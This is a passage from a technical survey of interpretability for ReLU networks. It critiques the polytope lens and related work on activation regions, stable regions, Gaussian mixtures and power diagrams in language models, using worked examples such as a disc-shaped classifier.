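The point (0.9, 0.1) lies in the first wedge, where S = 0.320x = 0.288. In the exact explanation, x contributes 0.288 and y contributes nothing, but raising y to 0.8 moves the point outside the disc, to a wedge where S = 0.385. The "why" explanation from Woods and colleagues would add that x is below 1 and that y is between −0.199x and 0.199x. These inequalities describe a triangle, and nothing in the explanation indicates a circle. Two of the triangle's sides only mark where the map changes, since the points just across them are also inside the disc.

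Averaging over the whole dataset doesn't help. If the data are spread evenly around the centre, the average coefficients are zero. The average contributions of x and y are equal and positive, which shows that both matter but not how they combine.

Even a complete list of the 16 vectors doesn't determine the function unless we also know which wedge each vector belongs to. If we give each wedge the vector of the opposite wedge, the list stays the same but the function becomes −S, which is highest at the centre instead of lowest.

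To recover the disc, we have to follow the coefficients from wedge to wedge. At each boundary, one detector switches on and the opposite one switches off. Together, these changes add a vector of length 2/16, perpendicular to the boundary, to the coefficient vector, turning it by 22.5° without changing its length. After 16 crossings, the coefficient vector has made one full turn, always pointing away from the centre. Since S is zero at the centre and its outward slope is nearly the same in every direction, S must be close to a constant times the distance from the centre.

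The direction in which the coefficient vector turns distinguishes this function from others with the same regions. If the output weights follow cos 2φ, which gives the XOR-shaped function in the previous section, the vector turns clockwise as we go anticlockwise around the centre, and its length varies between 0.104 and 0.216.

This suggests a test for BlueDot's classifier, using the country-score gradients that the runner-up computed. Plotting each gradient's angle against the text's angle around the centre would show whether the gradients turn as they would for a disc. They should point inwards, because the country score falls with distance from the centre.

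### Merging similar regions

If many regions have nearly the same map, a shorter list of maps might describe the network well. Few neighbouring regions have exactly the same map, as *SkelEx and BoundEx* (2023) also found, so shortening the list usefully requires merging regions whose maps are only approximately equal.

The disc reader shows what approximate merging can lose. Neighbouring wedges have similar maps, with a cosine of 0.92 between their coefficient vectors. Suppose we merge equal groups of neighbouring wedges and give each group its average vector:

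| Maps kept | Resulting boundary | Largest error against the best-fitting circle |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16-sided polygon | 1.0% |
| 8 | octagon | 4.0% |
| 4 | square | 17% |
| 2 | two parallel lines | not closed |
| 1 | none | not closed |

With two maps the disc becomes a slab, and with one map the coefficients cancel. With 160 detectors, neighbouring vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.999, but vectors on opposite sides of the centre still point in opposite directions, so similarity between neighbours doesn't show that a few maps are enough.

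The MNIST study by Sattelberg and colleagues tested merging on real networks by clustering their maps, regardless of where the maps' regions were. With all its maps replaced by one average map per digit score, their network with one layer of 128 neurons performed about as well as a linear classifier. Similar averaging reduced the accuracy of Inception-v3 and ResNet-152 to near chance. As the previous section described, Inception recovered much faster than ResNet as the number of maps grew.

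Two small convolutional networks had low accuracy until they were given many maps. With 10,000 maps per score, their accuracy exceeded the 128-neuron network's original 96.0%. According to the study's discussion, ten clusters preserve much of the accuracy of every network except ResNet, but this overstates the result for the convolutional networks. In a network trained to separate a disc from a ring, the 90 maps that Sattelberg and colleagues identified formed a few clusters. A closed boundary needs at least three different maps, so clustering must preserve some of the changes in the boundary's direction.

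Cheng, Na and Li (2026), in *REALM*, merge regions by the similarity of their activation patterns instead. They train a wide network with one hidden layer to imitate the original, cluster its patterns and fit a new linear model to each cluster. They use a separate linear classifier to explain which cluster an input belongs to. On MNIST, the method nearly matched the original network's performance. On tabular data, it outperformed the other interpretable models they tested, but not the strongest black-box ones. On California house prices, they used 150 clusters, and the linear classifier predicted the cluster less accurately than on simpler datasets. The new linear models approximate the original network, so this shorter description is no longer exact.

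### When one region is enough

A defender of the method can reply that explaining one decision doesn't require explaining the whole function. A person who wants to know why a network rejected their application is asking about one input, which the network scored with one affine map. That map comes from the network's own weights, so it isn't an approximation. Monke and colleagues call such explanations "ground truth" for this reason, though they acknowledge that "importance" has more than one meaning.

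This defence works for questions about changes that stay inside the region. To find the distance from the input to the region's nearest boundary, we divide the absolute value of each neuron's preactivation by the length of that preactivation's gradient with respect to the input, and take the smallest result.

Barua and colleagues instead divide by the length of the neuron's own weight vector. For later layers, this gives a distance in a hidden space. If earlier layers stretch distances, it overstates how far the input can move before crossing a boundary. Even by this measure, the regions are small. In the three-layer Iris network, half of the test flowers were within 0.109 of a boundary, on features scaled to have a standard deviation of one.

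Explaining a classifier one region at a time works well for the coat and pullover network with constrained weights, since one map covers 98% of its training images. It works poorly when a network gives nearly every MNIST image its own region. The maps are just as exact, but the explanation of one image need not apply to any other.

In the disc reader, how well the local map explains the network's answer depends on where the point is. At (0.9, 0.1), the local map correctly shows that the smallest change that takes the point outside is to raise x by 0.1. At (0.05, 0), the same map correctly shows that raising x by 0.95 would take the point outside, but it also implies that lowering x never would. In fact, the network classifies the point as outside once x falls below −1. The local map is therefore a good explanation of why a point near the edge is only just inside, but a poor explanation of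 why a point near the centre is inside.

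## Grouping activation patterns by meaning: the polytope lens

A map that explains one region may not apply anywhere else, and merging similar maps can lose a closed shape. In 2022, Black and colleagues proposed grouping regions by meaning instead. In their polytope lens, the basic unit for explaining a network is a group of nearby activation regions whose inputs have something recognisable in common. They proposed this unit as an improvement on the usual one, a direction in activation space.

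### The case against directions

Researchers had turned to directions because single neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to dog noses and metal poles. One in GPT-2 Medium responds to commas in lists, some prepositions, and adjectives such as "small" and "tired". A well-chosen direction, which combines several neurons, is often monosemantic (it has one meaning) even when the individual neurons are not. On this view, the direction of an activation vector encodes which feature is present, and its length encodes how strongly it is present.

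Black and colleagues object that changing an activation vector's length can also change its meaning. They multiplied all of an image's activations in one layer of InceptionV1 by the same number, which doesn't change the vector's direction, and the predicted class changed, for example from cougar to cheetah when they scaled the activations up. They argue that in a fully linear network, scaling would multiply every class score by the same factor, so the prediction would stay the same.

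The small network with neurons A, B, C and E shows how this can happen. Along the direction (1, 1), the input is (t, t), and E is on only for t between ¼ and ¾:

| t | A | B | C | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | on | on | off | off |
| 0.4 | on | on | off | on |
| 0.6 | on | on | on | on |
| 0.8 | on | on | on | off |

If E detected some feature, that feature would appear and then disappear again along a single direction.

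Inside a polytope, the network applies one affine map, so a direction should keep the same meaning throughout. Crossing a boundary switches only one neuron, so the maps on either side should be similar. A network can therefore treat two inputs alike by placing them in nearby polytopes, which makes a group of such polytopes a natural candidate for a feature. Black and colleagues measure how close two polytopes are by the Hamming distance between their activation patterns, which is the number of neurons whose state differs.

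### Checking the premises

A direction's meaning can change even inside a single polytope, because the affine map there includes a constant, which doesn't grow when we scale the activations. Suppose two class scores at distance t along a ray are t and ½t + 1, and the ray stays within one polytope. The second score is higher until t = 2 and the first is higher after that, although no neuron has switched on or off. So a change of class under scaling doesn't show that the activations crossed a polytope boundary.

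ReLU alone doesn't make the meaning of a direction depend on scale. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the activations by a positive number multiplies every later preactivation by the same number, so no neuron switches on or off and the predicted class stays the same. The scaling experiment is therefore evidence about biases as much as about ReLU.

The premise that nearby polytopes have similar maps depends on the weights, and Black and colleagues assume that no neuron has unusually large ones. If a neuron in the last hidden layer has incoming weights w and outgoing weights u, switching it on or off changes the network's matrix by u·wᵀ, which is small only if the weights are small. For earlier layers, the change also depends on which later neurons are on. Small changes also add up, as in the disc reader, where opposite wedges have opposite maps.

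Hamming distance can also be a poor guide to distance in space. Lewandowski and colleagues found that the activation pattern can move back towards an earlier one along a straight path. In the table, the path from t = 0.2 to t = 0.8 crosses three boundaries, but the Hamming distance between its ends is only 1 because two of the crossings are E switching on and then off again.

Black and colleagues claim only that similar patterns tend to go with similar maps, so none of this refutes their proposal. But it means their case for the lens depends on experiments, in which they tested three predictions.

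### Clusters with one meaning

They predicted that a polysemantic direction would overlap with several groups of polytopes, each with one meaning. To find such groups, they used HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense clusters of points without needing the number of clusters in advance. In InceptionV1, they clustered the activations of layer 4c at one position in the image. In GPT-2 Small, they clustered the activations of the GELU layers, which correspond to ReLU layers. Sharkey later explained that they took six words or word pieces from each passage of 1,024 and used all 3,072 neurons of a layer.

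Most clusters had one recognisable meaning. Some in InceptionV1 contained particular kinds of animal, and some in GPT-2 contained DNA strings or specific emotional states. Black and colleagues then clustered activation patterns by Hamming distance, using only whether each neuron was above or below zero. This also produced meaningful clusters, including one for "http" and "https" in an early layer of GPT-2, and others in later layers for decimal points, spans of time, and synonyms for the patients in a medical trial. Black and colleagues were less sure what some other clusters meant, and captioned one as words followed by commas "(or conjunctive pronouns?)".

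It is mildly surprising, as the paper says, that clustering patterns works almost as well as clustering activations. Part of the reason is that the on/off states of thousands of neurons confine an activation to a small part of space, which would be true even without training. A randomly oriented boundary through the origin separates two vectors at an angle of θ degrees with probability θ/180. With thousands of neurons that have such boundaries, the Hamming distance between two patterns is a good measure of the angle between the inputs. If similar texts already have similar activations, a layer with random weights would give them similar patterns, and clustering would find the same groups.

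Black and colleagues compare against an untrained network only for their other two predictions, though that control would have been useful here too. They also don't give the share of clusters that had one meaning, or describe any blind labelling. The clusters are good evidence that small parts of activation space tend to have one meaning but, as they acknowledge, we should expect this of any approximately smooth function, and nearest-neighbour search already relies on it.

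Black and colleagues then tested whether directions group activations by meaning less well than pattern clusters do. They found 64 directions in layer 4 of GPT-2 using non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates each activation vector as a sum of non-negative multiples of a few learned vectors. For each direction, they checked which pattern clusters the closest activations belonged to. The directions were largely monosemantic, whereas a strong version of the polytope lens would predict a mixture of meanings as a direction passes through different polytopes. The same procedure also found monosemantic directions in InceptionV1. Black and colleagues concluded that some directions keep one meaning across all the polytopes of a layer.

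This comparison may have unfairly favored directions. The patterns seem to come from layer 4's own neurons, and multiplying a layer's preactivations by a positive number doesn't change which of them are positive. These patterns therefore can't reflect a change of scale in that layer, which is the same limitation behind the original objection to directions. Patterns from later layers could reflect such a change.

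In an online discussion of the work, one reader suggested measuring only how far each activation lies along a single polysemantic direction, then checking whether the values fall into separate bands, each with a clear meaning. Such bands would be surprising, and much stronger evidence for the lens than clusters of whole activation vectors.

### Boundaries between classes

Second, Black and colleagues predicted that training would place more boundaries between different classes than within a class, for two reasons. Features in superposition interfere with each other, and a ReLU boundary between two feature directions can stop one feature from activating the other's neurons. A network also has to fold its inputs to make the classes linearly separable, and neurons switch on or off at the folds.

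"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" estimates the density of regions between two images by dividing the Hamming distance between their activation patterns by the Euclidean distance between their activations. The estimate is approximate because it misses neurons that switch twice between the two points. In the trained InceptionV1, the density was lower for pairs from the same class than for pairs from different classes, but this was not the case in an untrained network. The difference grew in later layers, as expected, because early layers mostly represent lines and textures, which are of little use for identifying the class.

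The p-value was 3.8 × 10⁻⁴⁶, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. But with many pairs, even a slight difference can have a tiny p-value, and Black and colleagues call this difference small. It looks larger in their chart because the vertical axis starts at 80%.

A difference this small might come from the measure itself. For randomly oriented boundaries through the origin, the Hamming distance between two activations is proportional to the angle θ between them. If both activations have length r, the Euclidean distance between them is 2r·sin(θ/2), which grows more slowly than θ. The measured density is therefore 6% higher for a pair at 90° than for a pair at 60°, even though the boundaries are unrelated to the classes.

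Training tends to bring images of the same class closer together in angle, especially in later layers. This could create a gap between same-class and different-class pairs even if training places no boundaries between classes. Comparison with the untrained network doesn't rule this out, because that network hasn't separated the classes. Comparing same-class and different-class pairs with equal angles and lengths would rule it out.

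Black and colleagues also moved gradually from one image's activations to another's and measured the density of polytope boundaries along the way. The density was highest in the middle, where the predicted class changed most, but they describe the trend as weak. When they averaged over 200 such paths, the density rose in the middle in the lower layers, which they attribute to the path leaving the range of typical activations. In later layers, the density fell along the path and the curve flattened. These averages give little support to the idea that boundaries gather between classes.

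Humayun and colleagues saw boundaries gather around the decision boundary late in training, which is better support for the prediction. In *Topological Signatures of ReLU Neural Network Activation Patterns*, Bosca, Tanweer and colleagues (2025) build a graph with a node for each region and a link between neighbours. They divide it with the Fiedler partition, which aims to split a graph into two balanced parts while cutting few links. In binary classification, the cut appears to correlate with the decision boundary. However, Gamba and colleagues found that some boundaries barely change the slope, so the density of boundaries is an imperfect measure of where the function changes.

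### A shell around the origin

Third, Black and colleagues predicted that region density would show how far we can scale a direction before its meaning changes. The network's predicted class should be stable where boundaries are sparse and change where they are dense.

"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" describes scaling activations in layer 3a of InceptionV1 and measuring the density of polytope boundaries. The density peaked about halfway between the origin and the original activation. When activations were scaled up, the density fell, yet the class still changed many times. The paper concludes that dense boundaries mark only the inner limit of the range in which a direction keeps its meaning. It suggests that the class changes at larger scales happen because a small change in the affine map can move large activations a long way. A simpler possible explanation is that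 the constant in the affine map lets two class scores cross where there is no boundary.

Even the inner limit is doubtful as a limit on meaning, because Black and colleagues found the same peak when they scaled random noise, which has no meaning. They describe the peak as part of a shell of dense boundaries around the origin, and suspect that it is related to the geometry of high-dimensional spheres.

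We can get such a shell from a single layer with random weights. Along the ray tu, where u is a unit vector, a neuron with weights w and bias b switches at t = −b/(w·u). Suppose the biases have similar sizes |b| and the products w·u follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The density of boundaries at distance t is then proportional to

t⁻² · exp(−b²/(2σ²t²)).

This is close to zero near the origin, peaks at t = |b|/(√2·σ), and then falls off roughly as 1/t². The peak's position depends on the biases and weights, not on classes or features.

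The untrained network had no peak, and scaling didn't change its predicted class. Black and colleagues attribute the constant class to something like rank collapse, where an untrained network's output is nearly the same for every input. They suspect a quirk of their version of InceptionV1, possibly its batch normalisation, but did not investigate. Zero biases would explain both observations, because all boundaries would then pass through the origin and scaling would cross none of them. This is plausible, since batch normalisation usually starts without offsets. Either way, the untrained network is a poor control. A better one would have random weights but biases as large as the trained network's.

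### Normalisation and random polytopes

Neel Nanda, who also worked on the modular addition networks, raised two objections in the online discussion. The first is about transformers, which usually apply layer normalisation to each layer's input. This subtracts the average of the coordinates and rescales the vector to a nearly fixed length, so two vectors that point the same way reach the next layer as almost the same point, in the same polytope. Nanda suggested that this would push a model towards meaningful directions rather than meaningful polytopes.

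The objection holds for a single layer, where scaling the whole vector can't change which affine map the layer applies. But adding a second feature changes the vector's direction, and can move it into another polytope even after normalisation. Scale also matters over several layers, because a transformer adds each layer's output to the unnormalised vector, and the same output changes the direction of a longer vector less.

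Sharkey agreed that such pressure towards directions was plausible, and said a network can have both meaningful directions and meaningful polytopes. If every boundary passes through the origin, the polytopes are cones, which are essentially directions. He considered the lens relevant only to what a purely linear account leaves out. *Re-Examining LayerNorm*, from Conjecture, the company where Black and colleagues did their work, goes further than Nanda and calls both directions and polytopes unhelpful for understanding normalisation.

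Nanda's second, more general objection is that explaining a network by directions doesn't require the network to be linear. The interpretable directions can lie between the non-linear steps, with each step turning some meaningful directions into new ones, as in Nanda's example of modular addition. Every ReLU network, even one with random weights, also divides its input space into polytopes, so their existence can't show that they are the right units of explanation.

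Region density differed between trained and untrained networks, so training affects the region boundaries. But the difference is small and has a possible geometric explanation, the scaling comparison used a network that may have had no biases, and the clusters weren't compared with any from an untrained network. So the experiments don't yet show that polytopes explain more than the activations they divide up.

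The modular addition networks partly fit Nanda's description, since we can describe the ReLU layer's input and output as positions on circles. But explaining how the layer doubles the angle required looking at where each neuron switches on or off and adding up the resulting pieces.

### One feature at a time

Black and colleagues weren't sure that the benefits of using polytopes justified giving up directions that apply everywhere. They worked with groups of polytopes because the number of polytopes can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. They also acknowledged that smooth activation functions blur the boundaries between polytopes, and that their approach didn't cover attention, which multiplies activations from different words together.

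Their most serious reservation is that clusters don't split a representation into independent parts. Each activation belongs to one cluster, so clustering is like a dictionary of features in which only one can be active at a time. BlueDot's classifier has eight yes/no features, which can occur in 256 combinations. A dictionary of directions might need only eight entries, but a clustering that captured every combination would need 256 clusters. The list of clusters also wouldn't show that half of them share the feature "food". Sharkey said that a cluster's single meaning may itself be a combination of features, which clustering will not separate.

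As a remedy, Black and colleagues suggested looking for directions rather than clusters in the space of activation patterns. Each direction would correspond to a set of neurons that tend to be on together across several layers. Sharkey expected these directions to interact, so simply adding them wouldn't always work.

A more recent method keeps the regions but allows variation inside them. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, describe the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B with a mixture of up to 32,000 Gaussian clouds. They write an activation as

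x ≈ μₖ + Wₖz,

where μₖ is the centre of cloud k, the columns of Wₖ are ten directions that apply only in that cloud, and z gives the position along them. One cloud in Llama covers film and fiction genres, for example, and its local directions separate fantasy from detective stories. (With more than one plausible cloud, the method takes a weighted average.)

Concepts often spread over several clouds. Of 670 clouds, 61% had a similar theme to at least one of their three nearest neighbours, but only 20% had a similar theme to all three. This partly supports the idea that a feature is a group of neighbouring regions.

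Shafran and colleagues also tested how much the region alone can explain, using a benchmark that measures how well a method can find and change a particular variable inside the model. In Gemma, the centres alone did about as well as the centres and local directions together when the variable was the continent, country or language associated with a place. When the variable was the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, the score dropped from 80% to 39% without the local directions.

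Steering the model's output towards a concept usually worked better with the centres than with sparse autoencoder features. The centres also usually beat DiffMeans, a supervised method that steers along the difference between average activations with and without the concept. Prompting and another supervised method, ReFT-r1, worked better still. *Through the LENS* (2026) applies the same approach to models that process both images and text.

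These results favour local descriptions over a single global set of directions, but they aren't evidence for polytopes. The clouds come from the statistics of the activations, and their edges don't have to fall where neurons switch on or off.

### What the patterns can reveal about a circle or a disc

Black and colleagues tested clusters and scaling, but not whether groups of polytopes can explain a circular layout or a disc-shaped readout. The lens may or may not work for these shapes.

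*ReLU Neural Networks, Polyhedral Decompositions, and Persistent Homology* (Liu, Cole and colleagues, 2023) gives direct evidence that activation patterns can preserve a circle. Liu and colleagues placed 500 points on a circle in the three-dimensional input space of a small trained network, and the points fell into 41 regions. They then applied persistent homology using only the Hamming distances between the 41 patterns. This method links patterns closer than a threshold and looks for loops that last as the threshold rises. A long-lived loop appeared at a Hamming distance of 2.

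The same experiment on ResNet-50, an image classifier with more than six million ReLU neurons, also produced a clear loop of activation patterns. The inputs were 50 mixtures of a poodle photograph and a Persian cat photograph, in proportions sin θ and cos θ, which form a circle in the space of images. The loop appeared because ResNet-50's boundaries were fine enough to preserve the shape of the input, not because the network had learned anything about the circle. A ring of patterns for the days of the week would therefore be weak evidence that a model uses the ring, unless a network with random weights failed to produce one.

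For a disc, the result depends on where the boundaries run. Take 16 evenly spaced half-plane detectors whose boundaries all pass through the centre, and a disc of radius 1. The pattern then records only a point's direction. For points 90° apart, eight detectors differ:

| Pair of points | Detectors that differ | Distance | Region density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both inside, at radius 0.9 | 8 | 1.27 | 6.3 |
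| One at radius 0.9, one at radius 2 | 8 | 2.19 | 3.6 |
| Both outside, at radius 2 | 8 | 2.83 | 2.8 |

The density is highest for two points inside the disc, so it does not show where the disc's edge is. Clustering the patterns would put points from both classes in every group. The Fiedler partition would not separate the classes either, because it would cut the ring of 16 wedges into two halves of eight along a line through the centre.

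If we move each detector outward until its boundary touches the disc, all 16 are off inside it and either five or six are on at radius 2, so clustering the activation patterns should work very well. The two networks recognise nearly the same disc, but the polytope lens would reveal it in only one of them.

BlueDot's classifier would suit a direct test because only one ReLU layer processes its country disc. A researcher could record which of that layer's 64 neurons are on for each text and train a probe to predict country from these on/off states alone. The probe should do well only if the boundaries run around the central clusters instead of through the centre. The control would be a layer with the same biases and weight-vector lengths but random weight directions.

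A second test would hold each neuron's on/off state fixed while moving a text's activation outward from the centre, so that the network keeps using one affine map. If its answer still changes from "country" to "no country" at the same distance as before, the change doesn't depend on neurons switching, and the activation pattern can't be what encodes the answer. If the answer no longer changes, the original change depended on crossing polytope boundaries, and the polytopes have at least some of the role that the lens gives them.

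## Regions of similar behaviour that span many linear regions

A single polytope is usually too small to explain much. In some trained networks, nearly every input has its own activation pattern, and crossing one boundary may barely change the output. Black and colleagues responded by grouping patterns, but they still start from the neurons' on/off states. Other researchers don't start from individual neurons. Some measure how far an activation can move before the model's behaviour changes, while others divide activation space by distance to a set of centres.

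### Flat stretches and sudden jumps

A stable region is a part of activation space within which a network's output barely changes. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues looked for such regions in five language models from the Qwen2 and OLMo families, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters (*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, 2024). They took the first layer's output at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of each of two prompts, giving vectors A and B. They then replaced A with A + α(B − A), ran the remaining layers, and measured how far the final activation moved as α went from 0 to 1.

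Between the prompt "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" in place of "very", the output of the smallest Qwen2 model hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. Between two prompts ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed at a nearly constant rate. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the first two prompts are in different stable regions and that the second two probably share one.

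The jump is better evidence than the straight curve. Models with random weights, which have no stable regions, also gave nearly straight curves. Each curve is scaled to end at 1, so its shape doesn't show whether the total change was small.

Janiak and colleagues suggest that the regions follow differences in meaning. In a larger sample, however, when a pair of prompts gave a nearly straight curve, the two prompts consistently shared a last token, even if the rest of their text was unrelated. The pairs with the sharpest jumps ended in different tokens. After only one layer, the activation at the last position probably still depends mostly on the token there, so the regions may reflect the last token more than the prompt's meaning.

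The jumps get sharper with training and model size. On 1,000 pairs of unrelated extracts from English books, the median curve was steeper for larger models in both families. In OLMo, the curves started nearly straight and steepened during training, and the steepening levelled off sooner in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the 7-billion one. Colour-coded maps of flat slices through activation space changed from a smooth blend to solid patches with sharp edges. The researchers saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma, and they don't explain the exception.

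### How many linear regions a stable region holds

These models use smooth activation functions, so they have no exact linear regions. In Qwen2, a smooth gate multiplies each neuron's output, and the gate's sign can stand in for "on" or "off". In the last layer of the smallest Qwen2 model, hundreds or thousands of the 4,864 gates typically had different signs at the two ends of the path, although the output usually jumped only once. Janiak and colleagues infer that a stable region contains many polytopes.

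The count is a lower bound on the boundaries crossed, because it covers one layer and misses gates that switch twice. But it doesn't show where on the path the gates switched. The last layer's input has already passed through the rest of the model, so it may barely change, then jump, then barely change again. Most of these gates could then switch at the jump, with few switching inside either stable region. The paper's discussion calls the evidence on size indirect, which seems fairer than an appendix's description of it as direct.

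A small ReLU network shows how a flat stretch can contain many activation regions. Let each layer compute

h(t) = max(0, 2t − ½) − max(0, 2t − 3/2).

The function h is 0 up to t = ¼, rises to 1 at t = ¾ and stays there. Each further application of h halves the width of the rise, so after five layers the output climbs from 0 to 1 within an interval of width 1/32. The neurons switch at distances of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/32 and 1/64 on either side of ½. This gives eleven activation regions, one on the rise and five in each flat stretch, where they get narrower towards the rise. Since the output is exactly constant in the flat stretches, the eleven merge into three linear regions. If the flat stretches had slight slopes that differed between activation regions, as we would expect in a trained network, all eleven would be separate linear regions.

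GPT-2 Large behaves somewhat like this. In *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) changed the activation at one layer and measured the effect at a later one. The flat stretches became flatter and the jump sharper with each layer in between. When they held the outputs of the feedforward layers (the transformer's counterpart of ReLU layers) constant along the path, the flat stretches disappeared. Holding the attention outputs constant made little difference. The flat stretches also appeared in a version of the model without layer normalisation.

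They then recorded which neurons had outputs above zero at each step, again as a stand-in for ReLU. The number of neurons that switched per unit of distance rose moderately at the jump in most layers, and didn't rise for a pair of prompts without a jump. This is the most direct link so far between stable regions and polytopes. It suggests that many neuron boundaries crowd together at the edge of a stable region, but the experiment used only a few prompt pairs and a model whose neurons have no sharp boundaries. Shinkle and Heimersheim suggest repeating it on the OPT models, which use ReLU.

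A stable region extends further from an activation in some directions than in others. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) describes models as more sensitive to changes in certain directions, even when the activation's length stays the same.

### Real and synthetic activations

If any two points in activation space had a jump between them, stable regions would say little about what a model has learned. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They moved activations around circles centred on the origin and measured how fast the output of several layers moved in response. (The circles are only measuring paths, chosen to keep the activation's length constant, and have nothing to do with circular features such as the days of the week.)

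Between two real activations, the speed usually rose to a peak, where the layers push the two sides apart. Between two synthetic activations with matching statistics, there was generally no peak. The height of the peak distinguished real pairs from synthetic ones with an AUC of 0.938 to 0.996, depending on the comparison. Separate slow stretches, which Finlayson and colleagues call basins, therefore seem to form around activations that text produces.

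The basins also affect behaviour. Moving the activation at a single token into a "refusal" basin made Llama 3 8B Instruct refuse a harmless request. Steering normally adds a fixed multiple of one direction to every activation. Finlayson and colleagues instead chose the multiple for each activation so that the result landed in the target basin. When steering from English to Chinese, this produced 19% fewer non-Chinese tokens than using a fixed multiple.

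### Power diagrams

Stable regions have no formula, so researchers can only find them by trying many activations. A power diagram gives regions an exact definition. It has a set of centres cⱼ, each with a weight νⱼ, and assigns a point z to the centre with the smallest value of

‖z − cⱼ‖² − νⱼ.

With equal weights, a power diagram is a Voronoi diagram, in which each point belongs to its nearest centre. For example, if centres at (0, 0) and (4, 0) have equal weights, the boundary between their cells is the line x = 2. If the first weight is 8 and the second is 0, the boundary is where x² + y² − 8 = (x − 4)² + y², which is the line x = 3. The squared terms cancel, so changing a weight shifts the boundary but keeps it straight. Raising the first weight to 24 moves the boundary to x = 5, which puts the second centre in the first centre's cell.

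Power diagrams are closely related to max-affine splines. If we multiply out the expression above, the term ‖z‖² is the same for every centre. The smallest value therefore belongs to the centre with the largest

2cⱼ·z + νⱼ − ‖cⱼ‖².

This is an affine function of z, so the cells are the pieces of a max-affine spline. Conversely, a spline with slopes aⱼ and offsets bⱼ has centres cⱼ = aⱼ/2 and weights νⱼ = bⱼ + ‖aⱼ‖²/4. When the two centres in the example have weights 8 and 0, the spline is max(8, 8x − 16), and its two affine functions are equal at x = 3. A ReLU neuron has two cells, with centres at the origin and w/2.

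In *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Ma and Wolfinger (2026) apply this link, which they credit to earlier work by Balestriero, to the last step of a language model. This step gives each token in the vocabulary a score that is an affine function of the final activations, and the model predicts the token with the highest score. The scores therefore divide the space of final activations into a power diagram with one cell per token. They define a concept as one or more of these cells. The weights determine the cells exactly, so no fitting is needed. But this is a narrow notion of a concept, since the cell for "Paris" contains only the final activations for which the model predicts "Paris" next.

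Extending the cells to earlier layers requires two simplifications. Each token attends only to itself, which makes attention linear, and a ReLU approximation replaces each smooth activation function. Every hidden layer then has linear regions, and Ma and Wolfinger label each region with the token that the simplified model would predict. But the highest-scoring token can change within a linear region, so one region may need several labels. The regions also depend on the approximation, since a closer approximation generally uses more and smaller pieces.

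Their reading method, the Geometric Lens, avoids both problems because it never computes a region. It takes one hidden activation, switches off attention to other tokens and runs the remaining layers. In one test, prompts described a fictional world in which Marseille and Lyon had swapped names, then asked which city the Louvre is in. The models mostly gave one of the two misleading cities. Reading layer 20 with the lens gave the right city in 6% to 61% of prompts, depending on the model and the city. In every case, the lens matched or beat the two other reading methods. These results are evidence that the lens is useful, but not that linear regions are the right unit.

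The direct comparison with vectors is less favourable to the power diagram. In Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, a linear classifier separated animal words from plant words with an error of 11.1% using the power diagram, and 12.1% and 14.5% using two vector-based definitions of a concept. The standard deviations were five to six percentage points. In Gemma-2-2B, one of the vector-based definitions did better than the power diagram, with an error of 8.7% against 10.8%.

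The weights helped more with hierarchies, such as recognising that "animal" includes "dog". The score for this is positive when the centre for "dog" lies on the "animal" side of the boundary between the two cells. The second centre lies on the first cell's side in the example with a weight of 24. Ma and Wolfinger describe this as one cell containing the other, but the second cell in the example still covers everything beyond x = 5. They leave steering to future work.

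### Regions fitted to activations

Shafran and colleagues fit their Gaussian clouds by starting from ordinary clusters, then adjusting the centres and local directions to make 100 million recorded activations as probable as possible. On the benchmark for finding and changing a variable inside a model, the mixture and several direction-based methods scored as follows:

| Model and variable | Gaussian mixture | Sparse autoencoder | Principal components | DAS |
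|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 85.7 | 71.7 | 70.0 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, answer position | 80.2 | 64.9 | 77.9 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 81.6 | 70.6 | 74.0 | 81.1 |
| Llama, answer position | 70.5 | 65.6 | 74.3 | 91.7 |

DAS learns its directions from labelled examples, so it has more information than the other methods. The mixture beats sparse autoencoders throughout, but this doesn't show that the regions are responsible. A single cloud with the same number of local directions did as well as the mixture on facts about places. On answer position, the single cloud scored only 35.0 in Gemma, and Shafran and colleagues take this as evidence that complex variables need local regions. But principal components, which are also one global set of directions, nearly matched the mixture in Gemma and beat it in Llama, so the single cloud may have had too few directions.

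*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) introduces a simpler way to group activations into regions. The method subtracts a common centre from each activation, rescales the result to unit length and compares it with a list of stored activations, called exemplars. If the nearest exemplar is within a threshold distance, the new activation joins its region. Otherwise it becomes a new exemplar. The regions are the cells of a Voronoi diagram on a sphere, and the threshold controls how many there are. Processing the activations in a different order gives different regions, although large, compact ones tend to reappear.

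On 500 concepts in an instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, the best partition had an average AUC of 0.937, compared with 0.911 for a sparse autoencoder under the same selection rule. The partition also needed about a thousandth as many tokens to build. However, a classifier that only counts words in the text reached 0.931 after training on labelled examples, so scoring well on this benchmark doesn't require much understanding of the model. The detector also scores each token by the cosine between its activation and the region's average, so it measures alignment with a direction rather than membership in the region.

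In a separate test that did use region membership, Rumbelow trained linear probes on the share of a text's tokens in each region. With 203 regions, the probes reached 82% of the accuracy of probes trained on the full activations, and with 20,295 regions they reached 90.5%. More regions preserve more information, but they don't separate features that occur together. In a small experiment with prompts that named two colours, a coarse partition had one region for each final colour, and a finer one had a region for each ordered pair. Neither had a region for the background colour alone. The clusters of the polytope lens have the same limitation.

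None of these three proposals tests whether its regions match stable regions. All three were also tried on Gemma models, the family in which Janiak and colleagues didn't see the usual pattern.

### Covering a circle or a disc with patches

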